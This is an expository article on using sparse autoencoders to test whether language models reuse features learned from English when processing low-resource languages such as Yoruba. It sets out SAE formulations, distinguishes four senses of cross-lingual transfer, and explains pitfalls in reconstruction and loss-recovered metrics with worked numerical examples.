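# Testing with sparse autoencoders whether low-resource languages reuse features from high-resource languages

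## Low-resource languages and sparse autoencoders

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Most of that text is in English and a handful of other languages. Researchers call a language high-resource when a model's training data contains a lot of text in it, and low-resource when the data contains little. Models often handle low-resource languages better than the small amount of training text would suggest. One explanation is that models reuse internal structure learned from English text when they process a language such as Yoruba. Researchers can test this explanation with sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that split a model's internal state into parts a person can often interpret.

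### Little text, fairly good results

*African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) examines FineWeb2, a public web corpus for training multilingual models. Of its more than four billion non-English documents, 13.3% are in Russian and less than 0.5% are in African languages, including Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, although people on the continent speak over 2,000 languages. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) reports that English makes up 42.1% of the pages in Common Crawl, the web archive from which many training corpora derive. The number of people who speak a language is a poor guide to its share of this text. Arabic, for example, has 4.1% of the world's speakers but 0.7% of Common Crawl's pages.

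Test scores fall by a much smaller proportion. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives results on Global-MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test in 42 languages, as a percentage of each model's English score. Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 99.2% in Swahili and 98.5% in Yoruba. The lighter Claude Haiku 5.5 reaches 87.0% in Yoruba, against 97.7% in French.

The gap is wider on harder factual questions. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in English, Nigerian Pidgin, Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba on 100 questions about Nigerian population and health statistics, and on the same questions about Britain and the United States. On the Nigerian questions, the three strongest models lost 14–35% of their English accuracy when asked in Yoruba, and three others lost 67–88%. Those percentages rest on small counts (Claude Opus 5 went from 28 right answers to 24), but accuracy also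 fell by 22 to 24 points on the British and American questions, where the average model got about half right in English. Letting the models answer Yoruba questions in English raised average accuracy on the Nigerian set by only 1.9 points, so difficulty writing Yoruba explains little of the loss.

On average, accuracy in Yoruba was roughly half that in English. This puts Yoruba speakers at a real disadvantage, but the gap is far smaller than the difference in the amount of text available. *Infini-News* (2026), an index of web news since 2016, contains about 507 million articles in English and 41,548 in Yoruba, a ratio of about 12,000 to one.

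Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, ask why models whose training text is over 90% English, such as Meta's Llama 3, do so well in other languages. They hypothesize that a model which learns one language in depth forms abstractions general enough to make the next language easier to learn.

Evidence for this from training runs is mixed. In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) trained models on equal shares of two languages and compared each with a model trained only on the target language. Their score is zero when the bilingual model needs exactly twice as many tokens in total to reach the same performance, which means that the partner language neither helped nor hindered. English was among the five best partners for 19 of 30 target languages. But the average score was negative even for pairs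 with a common script (−0.23, against −0.39 for pairs without one), and Urdu and Pashto did worse with every partner. Low-resource languages have much less text than English, so training on equal shares does not match their usual situation. Training curves also measure only performance, so they do not show what the two languages have in common within the model.

### Tokens, layers and activations

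A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes a result from the vector and adds it back. This running vector is called the residual stream. An activation is the vector for one token at one layer.

Qian and Scherrer (2026) ran most of the experiments in *Language Defaults Before Content* on Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model with 34 layers and a 2,560-dimensional residual stream. A 20-token sentence therefore produces 680 residual-stream activations, one per token per layer, each with 2,560 entries.

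The individual entries in an activation rarely mean anything on their own. Brinkmann and colleagues cite a neuron (one such entry) in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers therefore usually look for directions, which are combinations of many entries. They assume that a model uses far more directions than it has entries, and that only a few directions matter for any given token. If so, each activation is approximately the sum of a few directions from a long list, and researchers have to find that list.

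### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns such a list by rebuilding activations under a restriction. The language model stays fixed throughout. Researchers run text through it, collect the activations at one layer, and train the SAE on those. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard version as follows. For an activation $x$ with $d$ entries, the encoder computes $n$ strengths, where $n$ is usually much larger than $d$:

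$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\right)$$

The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ and the two offsets $b_{\text{pre}}$ and $b_{\text{enc}}$ are numbers that training adjusts, and ReLU replaces every negative value with zero. The decoder then builds the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ from the strengths:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}} = b_{\text{pre}} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\, d_i$$

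Each column $d_i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one direction in the space of activations. The full set of columns is the dictionary. A feature is one of these directions together with its strength $z_i$ on a given token; some papers call it a latent. Training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

whose first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction.

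The second term, an L1 penalty, is one of three common ways to keep most strengths at zero. It multiplies the sum of all the strengths by a constant $\lambda$ and adds the result to the loss, so every active feature increases the loss. TopK keeps the $k$ largest strengths on each token and sets the others to zero, which makes the second term unnecessary. JumpReLU sets a feature's strength to zero when it is below that feature's learned threshold.

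A toy case in two dimensions may help. Let activations be pairs of numbers, set the offsets to zero, and let the dictionary consist of three directions of length one:

$$d_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad d_2 = (0,\,1), \qquad d_3 = (0.6,\,0.8)$$

The activation $x = (3, 4)$ equals both $3d_1 + 4d_2$, with two active features, and $5d_3$, with one. Both are exact, so the squared error is zero either way, but the L1 penalty favors the second. With $\lambda = 1$, the penalty is 7 for the first and 5 for the second. The penalty also shrinks feature strengths. Lowering the strength of $d_3$ from 5 to 4.5 adds 0.25 of squared error but reduces the penalty by 0.5. The loss is lowest at 4.5, where the reconstruction is $(2.7, 3.6)$ instead of $(3, 4)$. Gao and colleagues list this shrinkage among their reasons for using TopK, which in their tests also gave better reconstructions for the same number of active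 features.

Suppose an SAE uses TopK with $k = 1$, its dictionary contains the directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, and its encoder measures how far $x$ extends along each one. For $(3, 4)$ it computes 3, 4 and 5, keeps the 5, and the decoder returns $(3, 4)$ exactly. For $(-4, 3)$ it computes −4, 3 and 0, keeps the 3, and the decoder returns $(0, 3)$. The squared error is then 16, out of a squared length of 25, because no direction in the dictionary points along $(-4, 3)$. If the first activation came from an English token and the second from a Yoruba one, the example would show roughly how an SAE trained on English fails when the model represents Yoruba along directions that English text doesn't use.

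### Width, active features and dead features

Real dictionaries are much larger. Their width, the number $n$ of features, is 16,384 in one widely used SAE for Google's Gemma 2 9B and 16 million in Gao and colleagues' largest SAE, which they trained on GPT-4. The number of features active on a token is called L0. In the SAEs that Qian and Scherrer used, L0 is in the hundreds, out of tens or hundreds of thousands of features.

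Comparing two SAEs requires knowing how many features each has and how many are active at a time, because increasing either number makes reconstruction easier whether or not the features mean anything. Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which an infinitely wide dictionary with features in every direction could reconstruct any activation from a single active feature but would reveal no structure.

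Many features also end up unused. Gao and colleagues count a feature as dead if it has not activated in 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of features died in their experiments. They initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a loss term that trains dead features on the reconstruction error left by the live features. With both changes, 7% of the 16 million features were dead. Their definition of dead can mislead in work on several languages because it depends on the text. A feature that responds only to a Yoruba verb form could be counted as dead after 10 million tokens of English.

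The error term, $x - \hat{x}$, contains whatever the dictionary misses, and an analysis of features cannot examine it. Some of this error may be systematic. Brinkmann and colleagues note that an SAE recovers a concept only if the model encodes it linearly, as a direction, and that some concepts may have other shapes, such as circles.

### Parallel text

Parallel text, the same sentences in several languages, lets researchers compare languages inside a model while keeping the content nearly the same. If a feature is active on an English sentence about a flood but inactive on its Yoruba translation, the topic cannot explain the difference.

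The most commonly used collection is FLORES-200, which covers 200 languages, up from 101 in its predecessor, FLORES-101. Azime and colleagues count 57 African languages among the 200. Qian and Scherrer used a later edition, FLORES+, whose test portion has 1,012 segments, each with the same identifier in every language. A thousand or so sentences are enough to compare features across languages but far too few to train an SAE. Brinkmann and colleagues used 250 million tokens to train theirs. Studies therefore tend to train on ordinary, unmatched text and keep the parallel sentences for testing.

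Translations can keep traces of the original wording. For this reason, Afolabi and colleagues had native speakers write their questions in the Nigerian languages first. In a test of whether languages share features, such traces could make two languages look more alike inside the model than everyday text would.

### Which languages count as low-resource

Papers differ widely in which languages they call low-resource. Song, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer*, count Korean, Thai, Vietnamese and Swahili as low-resource, and say that their results may not extend to languages with extremely little text. Others reserve the term for languages that have hardly any large corpora, such as Yoruba or Tibetan (the subject of *Adapting Large Language Models to Low-Resource Tibetan*, 2025). *DCAD-2000* (2025), a training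 dataset, classifies 13 of its 2,282 languages as high-resource, 142 as medium, 124 as low and 2,003 as very low.

A model's performance can vary widely among the languages that one paper groups as low-resource. Song and colleagues found that the Chinese model Qwen2.5-7B solved 95.2% of grade-school mathematics problems in English, 80.4% in Thai, 79.6% in Korean and 15.2% in Swahili. A finding about feature reuse in Korean is therefore weak evidence about Swahili in that model, and weaker evidence about Tibetan.

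Text counts are also not enough to classify a language as low-resource. Language detectors disagree about small languages: one of the two that *Infini-News* used found 41,548 Yoruba articles, and the other found 26,036. A language's relation to a high-resource language also matters. Nigerian Pidgin has only about 1,600 Wikipedia articles, the fewest of the four Nigerian languages in the study by Afolabi and colleagues, but the models lost less than 3 points of accuracy on the Nigerian questions in Pidgin, presumably because it derives from English and a model can read much of it as English. Results about "low-resource languages" are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which languages and which model were tested.

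### The question

The language model was trained mostly on English text. The SAE is trained afterwards, only on the finished model's activations, using whatever text the researcher chooses. Training it on Yoruba alone produces a dictionary that no English sentence has influenced directly. However, the model that produced those activations was trained on thousands of times more English than Yoruba. Does a dictionary learned from a low-resource language contain features that the model first learned from high-resource languages, and how could one tell?

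## Four claims that "transfer" can mean

When a model does well in a low-resource language, researchers often call this transfer from a high-resource one. The word can stand for at least four claims about the inside of the model. For English and Yoruba they are:

- *Shared directions*: one dictionary can rebuild activations from both languages, using a few directions at a time.
- *Shared meaning*: a given feature is active on the same content in both languages.
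- *Shared use*: the model's Yoruba output depends on that feature.
- *Borrowed origin*: the model formed the feature from English text and later reused it for Yoruba.

The claims run from weakest to strongest, and each needs its own kind of evidence. Reconstruction quality provides evidence about shared directions. Researchers have to compare when a feature is active in each language to test shared meaning, preferably on parallel text. They have to intervene to test shared use, for example by setting the feature's strength to zero while the model processes Yoruba text and checking whether its predictions change. Borrowed origin is a claim about how the feature arose, so examining the finished model may not be enough to settle it.

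The shared-directions claim is also about a whole dictionary, whereas the others are about single features. A dictionary trained on English can reconstruct Yoruba activations badly overall and still contain a few features that the model reuses from English.

### Why no claim guarantees the next

Two languages can use the same direction for unrelated meanings. In the toy dictionary of three directions, $(0.6, 0.8)$ might be active both on English words about floods and on Yoruba words that mark a question. An English token and a Yoruba token could then have the same activation, $(3, 4)$, and the dictionary would reconstruct both exactly from one feature. This double use does a model little harm as long as the two kinds of word rarely appear together.

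Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) found something similar, with tokens instead of features, in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*. They trained models from scratch on two languages and mixed in invented facts, such as that a company named Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. Because they controlled how often each fact appeared in each language, they could measure how much reading it in one language helped the model answer in the other. A score of 100% means it helped as much as reading the fact in the language of the question, and 0% means it didn't help at all. In one run both "languages" were English, but the second copy used the same tokens for different pieces of words. The score was −2.6%, which is zero apart from noise.

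Shared meaning doesn't guarantee shared use either. A feature for plural nouns might be active in both English and Yoruba. In English it helps the model choose between "was" and "were", but Yoruba verbs do not change with number, so it cannot help the model choose a verb form there. Even where a language does mark the distinction, a model can represent it without using that representation to generate text. Brinkmann and colleagues noticed that some features with a strong effect on a probe (a simple classifier that reads a grammatical property from activations) did not have a similar effect on the text the model generated.

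A feature that the model uses in both languages may not have come from the high-resource one. The model may have formed it from both at once, or from a third language. Adding a second training language can also change how a model represents English concepts. In *Double Trouble* (2026), it changed where they lay along contrasts such as red versus white.

### Hard cases

A feature for digits can satisfy all four claims and still reveal almost nothing about Yoruba. The token "7" is the same in English and Yoruba sentences, so a digit feature will be active in both, and the model probably uses it in both, for instance to continue a date. The model may well have formed the feature from English text, since most of the digits in the training data appeared there. The same applies to punctuation. It makes sense to count features separately if they are active only on identical tokens, and to look for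 more demanding cases, such as a feature for the number three that is active on the Yoruba word *mẹ́ta* as well as on "3" and "three".

Identical tokens may still account for much of what people call transfer. When Gaber and colleagues gave their two copies of English separate tokens, almost no knowledge transferred between them. The score rose to 82.7% when they made each pair of matching tokens share half of their input embedding.

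English names are harder to classify. Suppose a feature for football clubs is active on the name "Manchester United" in a Yoruba news story. Because the name is English, this is weak evidence of shared meaning. Better evidence would be the same feature activating on a Yoruba description of the club that leaves out the name. However, if removing the feature changes which Yoruba words the model predicts next, the model's Yoruba output does depend on it, which is good evidence of shared use. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) had a related problem in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* with words such as "water", which is spelled the same in English and Dutch. They could not tell whether the model had gone through English to produce such a word, so they marked these cases separately in their results.

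Two languages with equal amounts of training text can share a feature that neither borrowed from the other. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-layer model on equal parts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English. They used cross-layer transcoders, relatives of SAEs that reconstruct part of what each layer computes, to measure how evenly each feature's activity was spread across the languages. The spread was most even in layers 5 and 6, and the pattern was similar in their models trained on up to 90% English. Since none of the four languages was high-resource relative to the others, none of these features has a borrowed origin by the definition above. The languages can still contribute unequally to a feature. For example, a feature for grammatical gender would have to come from French,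 German and Arabic, because Chinese nouns have no gender.

The claim of borrowed origin is hardest to apply to a feature that each language would have produced alone. *The Same But Different* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-2 small, an English model, with a Chinese model of the same size and design. Both had to complete sentences like "Susan and Mary went to the bar. Susan gave a drink to". The English model ranked the right name above the repeated one 99.5% of the time, and the Chinese model did so 84.5% of the time. Both solved the task in nearly the same way. Some components detected the repeated name, others steered attention away from it, and others copied the remaining name to the output. The models shared no training text, so neither language could have borrowed the procedure from the other.

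Suppose a single model had formed this procedure from English text and then used it for Chinese. That would count as borrowing, because the definition concerns what happened in that model. But Chinese text alone would have been enough to form the procedure, so the borrowing would explain little of the model's ability in Chinese. The use of the procedure in both languages would also be poor evidence of borrowing. The argument is weaker for Yoruba, because the Chinese model had plenty of Chinese text to learn from, while a low-resource language may not have enough text to produce the same feature by itself.

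Similar structure can even develop twice inside one model. Gaber and colleagues trained a model on two copies of English with separate tokens. The two copies' token vectors formed similar arrangements, and a linear transformation could largely map one onto the other. But matching tokens did not lie near each other, and the score was again −2.6%. Even the claim of shared directions would be false for such a model, at least for its token vectors.

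### English as an internal pivot

Researchers have proposed three general accounts of how a model handles many languages. In one, the model converts other languages into something like English in its middle layers, processes them in that form, and converts the result back.

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) tested this on Meta's Llama 2, whose training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. In one task, the model saw four French words with their Chinese translations and then had to translate a fifth, such as *fleur* (flower). They applied the model's last step, which turns a vector into probabilities for the next token, to the intermediate layers, a method called the logit lens. In the largest model, which has 80 layers, no language stood out in the first 40. From layer 41 to layer 70, the English word was more probable than the Chinese one. The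 Chinese word overtook it in the last ten layers.

To explain this result, Wendler and colleagues proposed that the middle layers work with abstract concepts, and that English words lie closest to those concepts because the model saw so much English. On their account, English is a pivot for meaning, but the model does not first produce English words and then translate them. They also measured how far the activations pointed toward the vectors for output tokens. That proximity stayed low until about layer 70, so much of each activation held information that the logit lens cannot detect.

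Schut and colleagues defend a stronger version. They had four models write sentences and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in earlier layers. In Mandarin, it did for 71% of words in Gemma 2 27B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, Cohere's 23-language model. The English equivalent appeared far more often for nouns and verbs than for function words. The researchers could also steer a model toward a topic more reliably with a direction computed from English sentences than with one computed from sentences in the language it was writing. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) summarizes a 2024 framework by Zhao and colleagues in which models likewise reason in English in their middle layers.

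Much of this evidence depends on the logit lens. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) applied several methods to the same activations and got different answers. The plain logit lens showed the most English. A method that compares each activation with clusters of activations from each language showed much less, and often favored the language of the prompt. English was a strong competitor in Llama 2 but a weaker one in the more multilingual Aya and Apertus. The steering result of Schut and colleagues does not depend on the logit lens, so it is better evidence that English has a special position in the models they tested.

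### A common concept space

The second claim is that the middle layers represent concepts in a form that belongs to no particular language. Brinkmann and colleagues base this view on grammatical features that many languages share, but they expect the concepts to be biased toward English. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) extends the idea to images and sound, and finds that the shared space can be interpreted through the model's dominant training language.

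In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in several languages. The same features for smallness and for opposites were active each time, and they led to a concept of largeness that the model expressed in the language of the question. In an intervention described in *When Meanings Meet* (2026), researchers averaged a concept's activations over several languages and copied the average into another run. The model could then switch to the new concept while still writing in the same language, which would not be possible if its representations were entirely language-specific.

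### Largely separate machinery

In the third picture, a separate "French Claude" and "Chinese Claude" run side by side, as Anthropic describes it. Few researchers defend this picture in full, but some results partly support it. Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, gave Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models multiple-choice questions in many languages. In the middle layers of the smaller models, the English wording of the answers was more probable than the wording in the question's language. In Gemma 2 27B, the wording in the question's language was more probable from layer 22 onward. Even the larger models could not access knowledge from other languages when working in Yoruba.

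Anthropic reports the opposite trend, with Claude 3.5 Haiku sharing more than twice as large a proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because Anthropic counted shared features, while the other result came from reading answers with the logit lens, which Bayazit and colleagues showed to be sensitive to method. A large model could share many features between languages and still express them in a form closer to the language it is processing.

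The best support for the view that models keep languages separate comes from experiments by Gaber and colleagues. When they tested an English–Arabic model with 360 million parameters on a fact in one language, having read it in the other language was worth 0.9% as much as having read it in the test language. At 7 billion parameters, the figure was 5.9%. Such complete separation is hard to reconcile with the performance of current frontier models. Claude Fable 5.2 does nearly as well in Yoruba as in English on Global-MMLU, and it is very unlikely to have learned all the facts tested there from Yoruba text alone.

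### What each picture predicts

| Claim | English pivot | Common concept space | Separate machinery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared directions | Yes, in the middle layers | Yes, in the middle layers | Few, apart from identical tokens |
| Shared meaning | Yes, and features specific to English are active on Yoruba text | Yes, and the same features are active in all languages | Rare, since each language has its own version of a feature |
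| Shared use | Yes, so removing English features harms Yoruba | Yes, so removing a common feature harms every language | Little, so removing English features leaves Yoruba mostly intact |
| Borrowed origin | Yes, from English | Possible, but languages may also form features together | Little to borrow |

A high cross-language score in the middle layers would count against separate machinery, but it would not distinguish a pivot from a common space. If Yoruba text activates English-specific features in those layers, that would favor the pivot, whereas if the features it activates there are equally active on French and Chinese, that would favor the common space. The model that Harrasse and colleagues trained without English also favors the common space, since it developed shared features with no dominant language to serve as a pivot. It does not rule out a pivot in models trained mostly on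 English text.

How much languages share may also depend on what the model is doing. Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, studied how models match verbs to their subjects in 29 languages. They copied the output of individual attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, from one run into another to see which heads mattered. Languages that change the verb for person and number relied on similar heads, while languages that don't, such as Chinese, resembled them much less. English fell in between and was closest to the first group in the third person singular, where its verbs take an *-s*. Even so, the overlap was only partial. A model could therefore share much of its machinery for verb agreement among languages that need it and still store many facts separately. The four claims would then hold for some of its features and fail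 for others.

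## Measuring how well a dictionary reconstructs a language

The claim that languages share directions depends on reconstruction quality. Researchers measure this by comparing the reconstructions with the original activations, or by putting the reconstructions into the model and checking how much worse it predicts text. The two measures can give conflicting results for the same SAE, and both can give one language a better score than another for reasons unrelated to the dictionary.

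### Error in the activations

Qian and Scherrer use relative L2 fidelity, which is one minus the length of the error divided by the length of the activation:

$$\text{fidelity} = 1 - \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert}{\lVert x \rVert}$$

In the toy dictionary, the L1 penalty turned the activation $(3, 4)$ into $(2.7, 3.6)$. The error has length 0.5 and the activation has length 5, so the fidelity is 0.90. Most other measures use squared lengths. The squared error here is 0.25 out of 25, or 1%, so a measure based on squares would give 0.99 for the same reconstruction. For a single vector, the squared error as a share of the activation's squared length is $(1 - \text{fidelity})^2$.

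Qian and Scherrer report fidelities between 0.90 and 0.96 for Gemma Scope 2, a set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models. Fidelities are lower for two sets built for other models, at 0.45 to 0.73 for Qwen-Scope and 0.26 to 0.55 for Llama-Scope. In squared terms, the error is at most 1% for Gemma, 7–30% for Qwen and 20–55% for Llama. Qian and Scherrer took these measurements only at the last token of the prompt, which is part of a fixed template such as "Answer:". The figures therefore provide little evidence of how well these SAEs reconstruct the words of any particular language.

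The fraction of variance explained (FVE) covers a whole set of activations:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t \rVert^2}{\sum_t \lVert x_t - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

The sums run over tokens, and $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation. A score of 1 means exact reconstruction, 0 means the SAE does no better than always returning the mean, and a negative score means it does worse. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to evaluate a single dictionary that serves four language models. Some papers report the fraction of variance unexplained, which is 1 minus this score.

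Fidelity compares the error with the activation's distance from zero, while FVE uses its distance from the mean. Suppose an SAE has a fidelity of 0.90 on every activation, so the squared error is always 1% of the activation's squared length. If the mean activation is zero, FVE is 0.99. If the mean accounts for 90% of the average squared length, the variance is the remaining 10%, and FVE is 0.90.

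### Damage to predictions

A model's loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The unit is the nat. To compute loss recovered, researchers run the model three times: once unchanged, once with reconstructions in place of one layer's activations, and once with zeros in their place. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, gives the standard formula, and *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) writes the same quantity as one minus a ratio:

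$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{orig}}} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{SAE}} - L_{\text{orig}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{orig}}}$$

The second form divides the increase in loss from reconstruction by the increase from deletion, then subtracts the result from 1. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, a public page on one SAE for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, reports a loss of 2.94 without the SAE, 3.05 with it and 12.44 after deletion, which gives a score of 0.99. Uniform guessing among Gemma 2's roughly 256,000 tokens would give a loss of about 12.45, so after deletion this model predicts about as well as uniform guessing.

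Because this baseline is so drastic, even an SAE that damages the model scores close to 1. Gao and colleagues substituted their 16-million-feature SAE into GPT-4 and measured a score of 0.982, but the resulting loss was what they would expect from a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

Comparing languages adds a further problem, because the model usually predicts some of them better than others to begin with. In this invented example, the SAE does the same damage in both languages:

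| | Original loss | Loss after deletion | Loss with reconstruction | Increase | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.0 | 12.0 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 0.92 |
| Low-resource language | 4.0 | 12.0 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 0.90 |

An increase of 0.8 nats cuts the typical probability of the correct token by 55% in both languages, from 13.5% to 6.1% in English and from 1.8% to 0.8% in the low-resource language. The scores differ only because the model's original loss is higher in the low-resource language, which leaves 8 nats between the original and the deletion loss, compared with 10 in English. A reader who saw only the scores might conclude that the dictionary suits English better.

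The baseline affects the size of this gap. Ognev and colleagues replace the activations with their mean instead of with zeros. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, warns that scores from the two methods are not comparable. If the mean vector gave a loss of 9.0 in both example languages, English would score 0.89 and the low-resource language 0.84, even though the SAE and the damage it does would be the same. A mean computed from English text could also raise the loss more in Yoruba than in English.

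*Gemma Scope* (2024), which introduced a large set of SAEs for Gemma 2, avoids the baseline by using the raw increase in loss as its main measure. It reports that SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B raised the chat version's loss only slightly more than SAEs trained on the chat version itself, but explained less of the variance in its activations. The researchers suggest that chat training added features with little effect on the next token. Similarly, an English dictionary could miss Yoruba directions that account for much of the variance but hardly affect the model's predictions.

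### One English-trained dictionary on nine languages

Brinkmann and colleagues published one of the few direct comparisons. They trained an SAE on layer 16, the middle layer, of Llama-3-8B, using The Pile, a mostly English text collection. They then measured loss recovered, with zeros as the baseline, on web text in nine languages:

| Language | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| French | 0.929 |
| English | 0.926 |
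| Indonesian | 0.921 |
| German | 0.903 |
| Dutch | 0.900 |
| Japanese | 0.876 |
| Finnish | 0.858 |
| Turkish | 0.852 |
| Chinese | 0.812 |

Differences in starting loss could easily explain the small gaps between the highest-scoring languages. Suppose, as in the invented example, that English starts at 2.0 nats and deletion raises the loss to 12.0 in every language. The English score then means that the dictionary increases the loss by 0.74 nats. The same increase would produce the Indonesian score if Indonesian started at about 2.7 nats, which is quite possible. It would produce the Chinese score only if Chinese started at about 8 nats, meaning that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of 0.03%. Llama 3 is much better at Chinese than that, so the dictionary almost certainly increases the loss more in Chinese than in English. Script alone does not explain the order,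 since Finnish and Turkish use the Latin alphabet but score below Japanese.

The table is good evidence that a mostly English dictionary covers most of what the model needs at this layer to predict French and Indonesian. It is weaker evidence about low-resource languages, because all nine languages have a lot of text on the web, unlike Yoruba or Tibetan. The results also cover only one layer, and there is no SAE trained on Chinese to show whether Chinese activations would be hard to reconstruct with any dictionary of this size.

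*Gemma Scope* reports a similar result using a different measure. It tested its SAEs on several parts of The Pile, and the loss rose most on Europarl, a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings. The paper conjectures that this happened because the SAEs were trained on predominantly English text.

### Which mean to subtract

FVE depends on which mean the formula uses. Suppose an English-trained SAE reconstructs Yoruba activations with an average squared error of 10. The activations lie at an average squared distance of 20 from the Yoruba mean. That mean has a squared length of 100, and its squared distance from the joint mean of English and Yoruba is 16. The same reconstructions then have three scores:

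- 0.50 around the Yoruba mean ($1 - 10/20$)
- 0.72 around the joint mean ($1 - 10/36$)
- 0.92 with no mean subtracted ($1 - 10/120$)

The Yoruba mean is the best choice for testing shared directions, because an SAE that returned it for every token would score 0 by the first method, but 0.44 by the second and 0.83 by the third. Such an SAE would have learned nothing about the meaning of any Yoruba sentence.

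*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a variant that divides the variance of the error by the variance of the activations, so an error that is the same on every token does not lower the score. If 4 of the 10 units of squared error came from a constant shift, the variant would give 0.70 instead of 0.50. Reporting both scores would distinguish a dictionary that lacks only a general "this is Yoruba" direction from one that fails to reconstruct the content.

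Researchers can also subtract a language's mean activation before the activations enter the SAE and add it back to the output. This changes the reconstruction as well as the score, so they should report these results separately.

Even after subtraction, a single direction can dominate the result. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied models in which a few entries take extremely large values on certain tokens, often the first in a text. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance, but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. If that direction holds a share $w$ of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

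$$\text{unexplained share outside the direction} \approx \frac{\text{reported unexplained share}}{1 - w}$$

When one direction holds 97% of the variance ($w = 0.97$), a reported 1% of unexplained variance becomes 33% once that direction is excluded. Such a direction could make an English dictionary seem to reconstruct any language well, because its large values depend little on the text. Leaving out the first position reduced $w$ from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but $w$ stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Researchers therefore need to check each model and compute FVE on the remaining directions if one still dominates.

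Scores so close to 1 also make languages look more alike than they are. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports SAE results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a spatial reasoning task. The explained variance was 0.9996 in English and 0.9965 in Chinese, but the mean squared error was nearly six times as large in Chinese (0.798, compared with 0.136 in English).

### How many features are active

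In the same results, English activated an average of 288 features and Chinese 268. This number can vary between languages with an L1 penalty or JumpReLU, but not with TopK. A language that activates more features has an advantage in reconstruction.

Ognev and colleagues' shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance on average across the four models with 128 active features per token. When they kept only the strongest features, about 59 per token, it explained 74.6%. A gap of several percentage points between two languages could therefore come from a difference in the number of active features alone.

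One remedy is to keep only the $k$ strongest features on each token in both languages. This is easy, but it restricts the SAE in a way that training did not. A better method is to train SAEs at several levels of sparsity, as *Gemma Scope* does, and compare the languages along the whole curve of reconstruction quality against the number of active features.

The uncorrected feature counts are still worth reporting. If an English-trained SAE needs 150 features per token to reconstruct Yoruba as well as it reconstructs English with 100, it may be approximating Yoruba directions with combinations of English ones. Judging by reconstruction quality alone would then overstate how much the two languages share.

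### Tokens and sentences

Tokenizers split some languages into far more tokens than others. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026) cites 2023 work by Petrov and colleagues that found 2- to 15-fold differences in the number of tokens languages need. A per-token average therefore covers a different amount of content in each language.

Suppose a sentence takes 20 tokens in English and its translation takes 50 in the low-resource language. An increase in loss of 0.8 nats per token then adds up to 16 nats for the English sentence and 40 for the translation. The per-token figure measures how well the SAE reconstructs, since it reconstructs one token at a time, while the per-sentence figure measures how much worse the model predicts the same content. Researchers can report both on parallel text. Similarly, 100 active features per token in both languages would mean 2,000 feature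 activations for the English sentence and 5,000 for the translation.

A common alternative is to divide the total loss by the number of bytes in the text. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) does this to compare two tokenizers on Nepali and English, because one covers about three times as much text with the same number of tokens. Loss per byte works reasonably well within a language, but it introduces another distortion between languages, because UTF-8 uses one byte for an English letter and three for a Nepali character. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) adds that loss per byte still depends on the tokenizer, because it equals tokens per byte times loss per token.

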